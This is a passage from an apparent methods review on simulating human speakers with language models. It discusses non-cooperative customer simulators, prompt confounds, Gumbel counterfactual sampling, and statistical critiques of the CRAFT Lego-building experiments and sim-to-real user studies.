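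In their example, a shop assistant recommends one of two products. Customers buy the first 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the second 20%. The recorded assistant recommended each equally often, so half of all conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant that always recommends the first product should reach 80%, but a simulator trained with "bought" and "didn't buy" as labels, and given them in the recorded proportions, will still produce purchases half the time.

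The problem gets worse in long conversations. At each turn, one can compare how likely a customer with this label would be to write a certain message to the new assistant with how likely the simulator is to write it. If the ratio of the two has a variance of at least $\eta$ at every turn, then the variance of the product of these ratios over $T$ turns is at least

$$(1+\eta)^T-1.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and 20 turns, this is about 5.7. Reweighting 500 simulated conversations to correct them would leave an effective sample of at most about 74.

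Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend controlling traits that are fixed before the conversation starts, such as low patience, and letting frustration grow or fade in response to the assistant's actions. They also suggest either updating the simulated person's state each turn, using only what has happened so far, or telling the simulator which assistant policy it will face. In the Lego task, the simulator could therefore be set to leave out a block's size half the time, but should not be set to confuse the Builder, because whether the Builder gets confused also depends on the Builder.

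### Simulated customers who are hard to help

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that combines several of these methods. The agents are language models that call software tools to do tasks such as booking trains and changing orders. Most simulated customers make these tasks easy, so this simulator adds four kinds of difficult behaviour while still giving the agent everything it needs.

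They started with a cooperative customer played by GPT-4.1-mini. A tracker splits the customer's goal into pieces of information and records which ones the customer has mentioned. If the customer tries to leave too early, the tracker makes sure that the remaining pieces come out. The difficult behaviours work as follows:

- **Unavailable services.** A model adds three requests to the customer's goal that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.
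- **Tangents.** A model writes an off-topic remark to suit a random persona and merges it into the customer's normal message. If the agent ignores the remark, the customer complains.
- **Impatience.** The customer may become angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information but hasn't finished. The chance of anger rises with each such event, and an angry customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.
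- **Incomplete messages.** A model shortens the customer's message to something like "Book train, 2", using real chatbot messages as examples, or the program cuts the message off partway. The tracker marks whatever was lost as unsent, so the customer says it again later.

These behaviours only partly match Grice's maxims. Tangents break Relation, and incomplete messages break Quantity and Manner. Impatience, however, is mostly a matter of tone, and unavailable services change what the customer wants.

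Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, with four attempts at each. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the agent made exactly the right bookings:

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Tangents | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
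| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |

Tangents reduced success the most overall, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative customers across these tasks and a second set involving airlines and shops. The agents more often failed to make any booking. They apologized much more to impatient customers, which used up some of their 30 steps per task.

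Keeping the goal intact makes these results much easier to interpret, because an agent can't fail simply for lack of information. But the agents didn't all face the same behaviour. GPT-4.1-nano ignored the most off-topic remarks and so received the most complaints, which partly explains its low score. This is realistic, and the comparison is fair if the question is how an agent copes with this type of person, but the scores don't measure how agents respond to equal amounts of irrelevant talk.

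Shim and colleagues also discarded and reran conversations in which the customer had failed to convey everything. This affected a few per cent of conversations in most conditions, but about 10% on MultiWOZ when customers were both impatient and asking for unavailable services. If those conversations were unusually chaotic, removing them would make the agents look better.

Shim and colleagues compared their simulator with one that simply described the behaviours in a prompt. When customers were both off-topic and incomplete, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 88% of attempts with the prompted customers and 76% with those from their simulator. For incomplete and impatient customers, the figures were 92% and 80%. The prompted customers were probably not very difficult. Nine human judges also rated their simulator as more realistic in about 70% of comparisons.

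### When a prompt changes more than it asks for

A prompt can also change features other than the one it targets, which is the feature bundling problem again. A Director asked to be vague might also write shorter messages, sound less confident, or play someone who doesn't understand the picture.

Gui and Toubia (2023) explain in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* why this happens even when a prompt changes only one number. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products from zero to twice the normal price. A survey of about 1,000 Americans confirmed that real shoppers buy less as the price goes up. The simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices and less when the product was cheap.

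To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left open. When the price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for competing products and a later expiry date. These guesses make sense, because in ordinary life a high price often means that similar products are expensive too. But the experiment is supposed to change only the price. A human participant's last purchase can't depend on the experiment because it happened beforehand, whereas the model makes up a simulated shopper's past from a prompt that already includes the price.

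The same reasoning applies to Directors. Let $x$ be something that the prompt leaves open, such as whether the Director has misread the picture. If $P_1(x)$ and $P_0(x)$ are its probabilities under the clear and vague prompts, then the simulator estimates

$$\sum_x P_1(x)\,E[Y(1,x)]-\sum_x P_0(x)\,E[Y(0,x)].$$

$P_1$ and $P_0$ have to be the same to isolate the effect of vagueness. Suppose the Builder makes a correct move 60% of the time when a clear Director has read the picture correctly and 20% of the time when a clear Director has misread it, and that vagueness lowers both rates by ten percentage points. If 10% of Directors misread the picture under both prompts, the success rates are 56% and 46%, and the difference is the correct ten points. If the vague prompt raises misreading to 30%, its success rate falls to 38%, and vagueness appears to reduce success by 18 points.

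Specifying more of the background helps but doesn't solve the problem, as Gui and Toubia found when they gave the simulated shoppers ages, incomes and other details. Adding a lot of detail can also make the simulation less realistic, because whatever the prompt mentions can influence the model. A real shopper may never think about the price of a rival brand, but a simulated one will if it is in the prompt.

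Telling the model about the experiment, including how the price varied, worked better and improved the results for every model tested. Researchers normally withhold this information from human participants, who may change their behaviour if they know what is being tested. The equivalent for a Director would be to explain that the game randomly assigns some speakers to leave out a detail, and that this has nothing to do with their knowledge, confidence or manners. It is unclear whether this would work as well, because a Director has to act on the instruction for 20 turns and might exaggerate it.

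CRAFT's private analysis allows a more direct solution. A researcher could have the Director write the analysis once and then ask for a clear message and a vague message based on it, so that both come from the same reading of the picture. This would require splitting the current single response into two steps, and it guarantees a match only for that turn, since the board may differ by the next one.

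### The same instruction in different models

Even a well-written prompt may not work the same way with another model. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated users often take instructions about their behaviour to unnatural extremes, and that these extremes vary greatly between models. It calls this directive amplification. According to the summary of these results in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), identical instructions led to obvious signs of role-play in 0% to 19.4% of cases, depending on the model. If "be slightly vague" makes one model leave out a colour and another talk in riddles, we can learn little from a difference between their teams about how well they handle vagueness.

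Models can also do less than they are instructed to. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) tested whether simulated users carry out instructions about what to do in their next message. For one system, accuracy averaged 50% and ranged from 33% to 76% across six kinds of instruction.

Even a small change in manners may have wider effects. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), adding a line that limited polite expressions to one or two per conversation moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty category, and the agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%. Some of this could be ordinary variation between runs, but researchers shouldn't assume that such a change is harmless.

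A prompt may also get the average right but affect the wrong people. Chen compared simulated customers with real ones in conversations with a sales chatbot and found that the simulated versions of people who didn't buy were too interested. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth. But the gap between its errors for non-buyers and for buyers barely changed, because the model now made the buyers too reluctant. A Director could likewise send vague messages at a realistic overall rate but at the wrong moments.

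Simulators built on different models can behave differently even without a special instruction. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared how real and simulated users respond after a chatbot challenges or endorses their opinion. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of replies after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement, while one simulator based on a GPT model did so 27.1% of the time in both cases. Three other simulators, one based on GPT and two on Claude, responded much more like the real users. So a researcher who changes the model has to check the simulator again.

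### Checking that only the intended thing changed

A manipulation check tests whether the intended property of speech changed and other properties did not. For example, in one part of Quantity, the less cooperative Directors are supposed to leave out whether a block is large or small, so the check tests whether they omit only that.

To hide a block's size, the Director has to leave out more than the word "large". One of CRAFT's example messages asks for a large orange block across the middle and right side of the bottom layer. Even without "large", the Builder can tell that the block covers two places, so the Director must name only one, as in "put an orange block in the middle of my bottom layer." A good test is therefore whether someone who sees only the message can tell the size.

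| Property | Should it change? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can tell the block's size | Yes, from nearly always to rarely | Show readers the message alone |
| Colour, layer and one position are present | No | Count them |
| Stated facts contradict the picture | No | Compare them with the picture |
| Instructions concern a finished wall | No | Compare them with the board |
| Length | Down by a few words | Count words |
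| Confidence and politeness | No | Ask readers who don't know the condition |
| Private analysis identifies a missing block and its size | No | Compare it with the picture and board |

The researcher should run this check on the same saved boards under both conditions. *Intent Speaks Louder* tests its simulated users this way, generating a message for each of the six instructions at each of 48 points in conversations. It then scores separately whether the user followed the instruction, stayed coherent, gave appropriate information and remained in character. Comparing whole games would be misleading, because leaving out sizes leads to wrong blocks, which give Directors a good reason to write longer messages later.

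Finding no significant difference is also not enough to show that a property stayed the same. If about 10% of messages contain a false statement and there are 48 messages per condition, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points takes nearly 280 messages per condition, although comparing messages from the same boards may lower that number somewhat.

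It is better to use a program as the judge than a language model where a program can do the job. VanderHoeven and colleagues used two models to judge Qwen Directors they had trained with IPO. GPT-4.1-mini found the right layer in 90% of messages, while GPT-5.4-mini found it in only 49%. Their judge also had to answer yes or no to whether a message gave the right size. A message that didn't mention size would probably get a "no", as would one that gave the wrong size, so an omission would look like a falsehood. Recording each detail as right, wrong or missing avoids this.

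Length is a poor substitute for such a check. VanderHoeven and colleagues used it as one measure of Quantity, but across all their Directors, the correlation between length and move correctness was −0.008 with either Builder. They concluded that using few words does not alone make a message too brief.

Even if the messages pass every test in the table, the Builder may get the missing detail from somewhere else. Each entry on CRAFT's list of correct moves includes the block's size, so a Builder with that list could choose the large orange block even if the Director never mentioned its size. To measure the effect of the omission, the researcher would have to take the list away.

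## Running and comparing simulated conversations

Once two versions of a message differ only in the intended way, a researcher can continue the game from each one as many times as needed and compare how the games end.

### Branching from a saved turn

The state of a CRAFT game consists of the target, the board, the conversation so far, the turn number and the Directors' personalities. All of this fits in a text file, so copying a game is easy. The procedure is:

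1. Play a game normally up to a chosen turn and save its state.
2. Make a copy and change one thing in it, such as a single message or one Director's instructions from then on.
3. Continue both versions many times with the same models and the same number of turns left.
4. Subtract one version's average outcome from the other's, then do the same for other targets.

Branching at the first turn compares two policies over whole games. Branching later removes differences from earlier in the game, but limits the comparison to situations that ordinary Directors get into.

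It matters how the researcher divides the runs. With $S$ targets and $m$ runs of each version per target, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\left(\tau^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\right)},$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true effect varies between targets and $\sigma$ is how much the outcome varies between runs of the same version. Suppose that $\tau$ is 5 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 10. Playing 20 targets 20 times in each version takes 800 games and gives a standard error of 1.3 points. Playing 200 targets twice in each version also takes 800 games but gives 0.8. So for an average effect, new targets are worth more than repeats. Repeats are necessary for finding out what a change does in one particular situation.

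Either plan is slow. Nath and colleagues report that a 20-turn game with GPT-4o as the Directors takes about 12 minutes, so 800 games played one after another would take 160 hours. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026), which trains models to ask useful questions, also avoids exact branching because it takes too much computation. Exact branching would judge a question by trying alternatives from the same conversation history. *ECHO* instead compares parallel conversations at the same turn number, although by then they have reached different situations. That may be good enough for training, but an evaluation done this way would compare questions asked in different situations, which is the problem branching is supposed to solve.

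### The average game and one particular game

A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it calculates from the preceding text. If the researcher repeatedly continues both versions with fresh random draws, the difference between their averages estimates the average effect of the change from that state. It doesn't show what would have happened in one particular game, because a different result could come from the change or from different random draws. To find that out, the researcher has to keep the random draws the same.

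Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, show how to do this. For each possible next word $v$, the model calculates a score $\lambda_v$. The program adds a random number $U_v$ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total:

$$\arg\max_v\,(\lambda_v+U_v).$$

This selects every word with exactly the probability the model gave it, and all the randomness comes from the numbers $U_v$. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing by storing these numbers, changing the prompt to request a different grade, and reusing the numbers. For text whose numbers were not stored, Ravfogel and colleagues draw sets of numbers that would have produced it. Many sets would have done so, so the result is a range of possible alternatives.

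Suppose that a Director says "yellow" with probability 0.6 and "green" with probability 0.4, and that a clearer question from the Builder raises "yellow" to 0.7. Here is what to expect in 100 games:

| Original answer | New answer, fresh draws | New answer, same Gumbel numbers | New answer, another sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow (60 games) | 42 yellow, 18 green | 60 yellow | 30 yellow, 30 green |
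| green (40 games) | 28 yellow, 12 green | 10 yellow, 30 green | 40 yellow |

With the Gumbel numbers held fixed, a Director who said "yellow" still says it, because "yellow" has only become more likely. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this property counterfactual stability. The sampler in the last column draws one number between 0 and 1 and chooses "yellow" if the number is below 0.6 in the original game, or above 0.3 in the altered one. Its probabilities are correct, but a draw below 0.3 gives "yellow" only in the original game, even though "yellow" is more likely in the altered one.

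All three columns contain 70 yellows, so the average effect is the same, but the columns differ on individual games. A Director who said "green" would have switched in a quarter of cases under one sampler and in every case under the other. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that probabilities alone cannot show which sampler is right, and they defend the Gumbel version mainly by citing its long use in research on human choice.

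For a simulator, this is less of a problem than it sounds, because the researcher can look up which sampler the program uses, which isn't possible for the Director in Group 3. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the standard sampler in PyTorch, a popular software library, works in the Gumbel way. The question of what a simulated Director would have said therefore has a definite answer, although it depends on a programming choice that doesn't affect the averages.

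Reusing the same random numbers to choose words may also fail to preserve anything that matters. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In an altered game, the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the random numbers favours option 2 again, which turns a cautious player into a reckless one. Something similar would happen in a Lego game as soon as one message became a word longer, because the random numbers would then apply to the wrong words.

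Their solution is to carry over the meaning of the choice instead, in this case caution. The researcher labels each possible action as cautious or bold, infers the player's tendency from the original choice, and picks a matching action in the new situation. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. However, the researcher has to decide which features of meaning to preserve, and the result then describes cautious players as a group rather than this particular player.

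Reusing random numbers is more useful in practice for comparing averages. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that it leaves the average difference between two models unchanged and reduces its variance by twice the covariance of their scores. On multiple-choice questions about computer science, they needed 40% fewer samples to compare two small Llama models, and up to 75% fewer when the models were more alike. Comparing very different models took just as many samples as before. Two branches of a Lego game probably become very different within a few turns, so the reduction in samples should be largest for the next move.

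Anyone who does this should report average differences rather than how often each branch wins. If "yellow" is the right answer in the example, the clearer question wins in 10 games and loses in none with the same Gumbel numbers. With fresh draws, it wins in 28 and loses in 18. The net gain is 10 games either way, but the win rates differ greatly.

Researchers can keep the random choices the same across simulated conversations only if they control the sampler. Nath and colleagues ran their open models without randomness, always taking the most probable word. But the Builder in every game was a proprietary model, and the companies behind these models don't guarantee identical output even at that setting. The published Lego experiments can therefore be used to estimate how games go on average, but not what would have happened in a particular game.

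### What the July 2026 experiments compared

VanderHoeven and colleagues played whole games on the same 20 targets under different conditions, keeping the start states and personalities the same. This amounts to branching at the first turn rather than in the middle of a game.

They first removed the need to share private information. Working without Directors, a single GPT-4.1-mini Builder that could see all three pictures finished with 92.2% of the target in place. When GPT-4.1-mini also played three Directors and everyone could see all the pictures, the team reached only 39.9%, 10.1 points above where it started. Teams of newer models did little better, with GPT-5.4-mini reaching 45.9% and GPT-5.6-Luna 42.6%.

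VanderHoeven and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of communicating. But the program also gave the lone Builder three correct moves per turn, while the team's Builder had only the tool for testing moves, so we can't tell how much of the 52-point drop came from adding Directors. Some of it probably did, because in CRAFT's own benchmark, where the Builder did get a list of correct moves, teams with GPT-4.1-mini as the Directors finished only 35% of the target, although with a weaker Builder.

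The main experiments restored the private pictures. The table shows the gain in completion, in percentage points, with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder:

| Builder's instructions | GPT-4.1-mini Directors, with tool | Without tool | GPT-5.4-mini Directors, with tool | Without tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.8 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Literal | 6.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 | −0.1 | 8.4 | 4.7 |

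The tool had the most consistent effect. It raised the gain in all six comparisons here and in three more that used GPT-5.4-mini in every role, and seven of the nine improvements were statistically significant. This is good evidence that testing moves against the target helps a Builder, but not that the Builder got better at understanding the Directors.

The Builder's instructions mattered less. Pragmatic instructions seemed to help in one column, made little difference in two, and seemed to hurt slightly in the remaining one.

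### Is a gain of 2.9 points real?

The case for pragmatic instructions rests on the first column, where they raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points. A target has about 23 places to fill, so the improvement is about two-thirds of a place per game. Each condition had 40 games and a standard error of 1.6 points. If the two sets of games were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{1.6^2+1.6^2}\approx 2.3,$$

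and 2.9 would be only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

The games were paired by target, however, and VanderHoeven and colleagues report a paired $p$-value of about 0.05. With 40 pairs, this requires a difference of about 2.02 standard errors, so the standard error must be about 1.4. The correlation $r$ between paired games then follows from

$$1.4^2\approx 2\times1.6^2\,(1-r),$$

which gives about 0.6. That is plausible, because the start state has a large effect on how a game goes. In the 200 games that supplied their training data, teams gained 28 points on average from an empty board but lost 5 when the first two layers were already in place. Comparing games with the same start removes much of this variation.

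There is still reason to doubt the result, because the 40 pairs come from only 20 targets, each played twice, and pragmatic instructions may suit some targets better than others. If the differences for a target's two runs have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 1.6 and the $p$-value to about 0.09.

The paper also makes eight comparisons of this kind, with two sets of instructions, two kinds of Director, and the tool present or absent. If the instructions never mattered and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would reach $p=0.05$ would be $1-0.95^8$, or about 34%. This figure is rough because the comparisons share baselines. The other seven $p$-values range from 0.13 to 0.74.

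VanderHoeven and colleagues also tried two more wordings of each set of instructions on six targets. With the second version, pragmatic Builders gained more than literal ones (6.8 points against 4.5), but with the third, literal Builders gained more (9.3 against 4.8). VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that the trends survive rewording. The tool's effect does, but the difference between pragmatic and literal instructions does not.

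They also suggest that GPT-5.4-mini already speaks clearly enough for a literal listener, because pragmatic instructions improved results by only 0.5 points with GPT-5.4-mini Directors, compared with 2.9 points with GPT-4.1-mini Directors. Only the larger improvement was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish a difference between the two. The gap of 2.4 points has a standard error of about 2.1 if the two estimates are independent.

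A better test wouldn't be very expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.9 points, a researcher would need about 76 different targets, each played once under each set of instructions. The true improvement is probably smaller than 2.9 points, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Detecting an improvement half that size would take about four times as many targets.

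### Do broken maxims cause failed moves?

VanderHoeven and colleagues claim that breaking different maxims leads to different kinds of failure. Based on Theorem 1, they expected failed moves after false or irrelevant instructions, and legal but wrong moves after padded, incomplete or ambiguous ones. They tested this with messages that happened to break a maxim.

A model judged the quality of each message by whether it had the right colour, size and layer. Moves succeeded more often when more of these details were right, a trend that is highly statistically significant but weak. Across all Directors, the rank correlation between the number of correct details and the correctness of the move was 0.06 with the older Builder and 0.07 with the newer one, so the number of correct details accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation in ranks.

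**Relation.** On some turns, a Director gave an instruction about its wall when the wall was already finished. When the Builder followed another Director on these turns, 73% of moves succeeded with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder and 82% with GPT-5.4-mini. When it followed the irrelevant instruction, 48% and 65% succeeded.

**Quantity.** According to the main text, longer messages from the untrained Qwen model tended to produce more failures with the older Builder. But the appendix reports a correlation of −0.07 for all Directors together, which means that longer messages failed slightly less often.

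**Manner.** Nearly all removals succeeded whether or not a Director gave two instructions in one turn, so this measure left almost no room for a difference. The average correctness score with the older Builder fell from 4.67 to 4.47 out of 6 when there were two instructions, which is well within the margin of error.

VanderHoeven and colleagues rank the maxims by how much harm breaking them does, with Quality first, then Relation, Quantity and Manner. They base the order on statistical significance, but a small effect can be highly significant if there are enough messages. Relation should come first if the maxims are ranked by the size of the differences.

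These comparisons don't show that the messages caused the failures, because a crowded board can lead to both. The appendices contain many more correlations, but none compares different messages on the same board.

The result for Relation has a more specific problem. The Builder was supposed to follow the instruction that made the most progress, and an instruction about a finished wall normally makes none. The Builder should therefore follow such an instruction mostly when the other Directors' instructions are no better, which is when a good move is hardest to find. This could produce a difference of 17 or 25 points even if the irrelevant instruction did no harm.

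Training the Directors comes closer to an experiment, because the researchers changed how the Directors spoke. GPT-4.1-mini judged that the Qwen3.5-9B model got 57% of the three details right before training and 96% after training with IPO. But VanderHoeven and colleagues describe the gains from DPO as fragile and say that IPO and plain imitation of good messages often made teams do worse. With the newer Builder, most differences were within the margin of error. These results are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is useless, because training changed other things too.

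### Better messages, worse teams

Nath and colleagues had already found something similar in CRAFT, where models that wrote better messages tended to have less successful teams. Six of the 15 models illustrate the pattern:

| Directors | Quality of private reasoning | Quality of messages | Excess removals | Team progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.56 | −0.12 | 0.63 |
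| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Excess removals are the share of turns in which the team tried to remove a block, minus the share in which the program recommended removing one. For GPT-4.1-mini, the excess is nearly eight of the 20 turns.

Nath and colleagues think good communicators lead their teams to make too many corrections. A Director who focuses on what only they can see will notice errors that the others miss and ask the Builder to fix them. When three Directors do this at once, the team can spend the whole game on repairs, which the paper calls a correction spiral.

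In one Qwen-32B game, two Directors kept asking for an orange block to be removed from the bottom layer, but it was in the middle layer. The third Director couldn't see that part of the structure but eventually endorsed the request. Each failed attempt left the board unchanged, so the Directors saw the same problem again. They also always chose their most probable words, which may have made the repetition harder to escape. Throughout, the program recommended that the Builder place a green block somewhere else.

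Across the 15 models, excess removals correlated with progress at −0.78 and explained 61% of its variation. Adding a score for how well Directors used their unique view raised this only to 63%. Nath and colleagues conclude that removals fully account for the link between that score and poor results. Fifteen models are too few to support this, because the correlation that remains after accounting for removals is −0.25, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.7 to 0.3.

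The correlation with removals is also partly arithmetic. A turn spent on an unnecessary removal can't add a correct block and may take one away, so teams with many such turns are unlikely to make good progress, whatever caused the removals.

The list of correct moves that CRAFT gives the Builder may offer a simpler explanation. The Builder was supposed to ask a question when no listed move fitted the messages, but it asked at most one per model in roughly 400 turns. It nearly always acted instead, and may have picked a move from the list when the messages were empty or vague. A detailed but mistaken request to remove a block would then do more damage than an empty or vague message.

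Gemini-3-Flash fits this explanation well. It had the lowest message score of all 15 models, and some of its messages were cut off or missing, but its team was the most successful. DeepSeek-Lite produced even more empty, garbled or duplicated messages, yet its teams made more progress than those of GPT-4.1-mini. A control with silent Directors would show how far a team can get on the list alone. If teams with silent Directors do better than most of the models' teams, the benchmark provides little evidence about whether good communication helps.

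Branching could test what causes the correction spiral. A researcher could save the Qwen-32B game just before the first failed removal, change "bottom layer" to "middle layer" in one message, and continue both versions many times. If the edited version soon recovers, the wrong layer caused the spiral. If the Directors find another block to remove instead, their habit of correcting things caused it.

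### An experiment on the same boards

The claim about maxims needs a similar test. Starting with the next move would be simplest, because the board is then identical for every version of the message.

Take 300 targets and save one board from an ordinary game on each, including both empty and crowded boards. At each board, one Director writes a private analysis, and a program checks that it correctly identifies the next block. From that analysis, the researcher prepares six messages:

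- a cooperative one;
- one with the wrong colour;
- one with the wrong layer;
- one that asks for a change to a part of the wall that is already correct;
- one from which nobody could tell the block's size;
- one that fits two different places.

The Builder should receive only this message, with no list of correct moves, no tool and no instruction to ignore the layer the Director names. Every board gets every message, so crowded boards can't get more of the bad messages. Comparing results by the message the Builder received, rather than by the instruction it seems to have followed, avoids the problem with the Relation result.

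With four runs per message, this takes 7,200 Builder turns, as many as in 360 full games. Suppose the Builder's moves fail 20% of the time after a cooperative message and 30% after a false one, and the true difference varies between boards with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the average difference would be about two points, so the experiment would easily detect the 10-point difference.

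The researcher should count failed moves, legal but wrong moves, correct moves and questions separately, because a single score would hide the distinction that Theorem 1 is supposed to predict. The prediction seems likely to hold for errors about the layer, since these often make a move illegal. Errors about the colour should be the hardest case for the theory because they don't.

A second round could add the other Directors' messages, unchanged, to see whether they correct the Builder, and then let the games continue to the end. Over a whole game, a false message might do less harm if another Director notices the mistake, or more if the group spends the next five turns trying to remove the block.

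## How simulated speakers differ from people

An experiment like this can show how a false or vague message affects a team of language models. The results may not apply to four people at a table, because models and people behave very differently in the Lego task.

### The table and the program

The table compares the human groups that Zhu and colleagues annotated with the teams that Nath and colleagues tested in CRAFT. The human averages leave out Group 7.

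| | Human groups | CRAFT teams |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Nine of ten groups matched all three pictures | Average completion from 27% to 72%, depending on the Directors |
| Actions with blocks | 33 on average, until the Directors are satisfied | At most 20 |
| Talk | 190 utterances, averaging four or five words | About two messages per turn, usually at least a full sentence |
| Gestures | 23 on average | None |
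| Which wall each Director sees | The group has to work it out | The prompts specify it |
| Help in finding a move | Directors watch and object | A list of up to five correct moves |

The results in the first row aren't directly comparable, because people could keep going until they were done, while CRAFT teams had only 20 turns. The average human group would still have needed 13 more actions when CRAFT ended the game. A bad instruction also uses up one of a CRAFT team's turns, whereas people can spend another minute sorting it out. Uncooperative messages might therefore slow people down without making them fail, yet lower completion in the simulator.

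Asking a question also takes up much less of the task for people at a table than it does in CRAFT. In the thirty seconds from Group 3, the Builder asked seven questions before removing a block. In CRAFT, each question takes a whole turn, so seven would use more than a third of the game. VanderHoeven and colleagues also count questions as failed moves in their failure rates. When Group 3's Builder asked "Right here?", a Director began to say "No" 0.2 seconds later, before the block was in the wrong place. A CRAFT Director can object only on the next turn, after the Builder has moved. For these reasons, vague and false instructions probably do more damage in CRAFT than they would among people.

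People can also point, which makes "Put it there" a clear instruction in person even though it is useless in text. They can also remember an explanation from ten minutes ago. It is unclear whether CRAFT's Builder can, because Nath and colleagues describe it in one place as seeing the conversation history and in another as seeing only the current turn's messages.

Other differences make clear speech less valuable in CRAFT. The models receive colours as words, so they can't disagree about whether a block is yellow or green, which was most of Group 3's problem. They also know where each Director sits, whereas human Directors have to discover how their pictures fit together, and a clear speaker could help them a lot. The list of correct moves can also fill in whatever a Director leaves out. It is therefore hard to say whether CRAFT overstates or understates the effect of cooperativeness, and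 the answer probably varies by maxim.

VanderHoeven and colleagues write that researchers would need to test their conclusions in real groups of humans and AI systems. They also consider simulations with AI agents inappropriate for studying irony and other social nuances, which depend on situation and culture. Nath and colleagues list the text-only setting and the help with moves among CRAFT's limitations.

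### Customers who make the job easy

Several studies have compared simulated speakers with people more directly, mostly in conversations with chatbots. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the same customers in 165 tasks, three per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

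The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing customers, and reached 77.8% with some of them. The rate was lower with the four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or characters than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' trouble following complicated role-play instructions.

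Real customers wrote a short message in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns, and people in 15%. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, whereas a person might just say that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o more often tried another approach (19% of turns, compared with 8% for people).

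Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

$$\mathrm{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\mathrm{ECE})+\mathrm{Eval}}{6}.$$

The four $D$ scores cover style, how customers share information, how they clarify things and how they react to errors. Each is an average over several features. If a feature has the value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, its score is

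$$100\times\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H},$$

which gives GPT-4o about 48 for its rate of polite turns and 7 for its rate of short ones. ECE measures the error in the agent's success rate. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the absolute difference between the success rates with simulated and human customers at each level, and average these differences in proportion to the number of tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match those that people gave after the conversation.

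The best simulator, based on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other, so ordinary variation between people does not fully explain the simulator's lower score.

A simulator with a higher total can still be worse for a particular purpose. GPT-5.1 has a higher index than GPT-4o (73.5 against 71.2), but its error in success rates (ECE) is much larger (0.172 against 0.096). GPT-4o's error is close to the 0.081 between groups of people, although its style score is only 31.5. A simulated customer can therefore sound unlike a person and still cause the agent to succeed about as often. ECE is the first measure to check when studying how speech affects success. The $D$ scores compare average rates, so a simulator in which every customer behaved identically could score 100 on them.

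Simulated customers were also too positive when rating the agent afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the survey, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The human participants were only playing customers, with goals the researchers had assigned, and someone pretending to want a refund may be more patient than someone who is actually owed money. If so, the study understates the gap between simulated and real customers.

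### Too little friction, or too much

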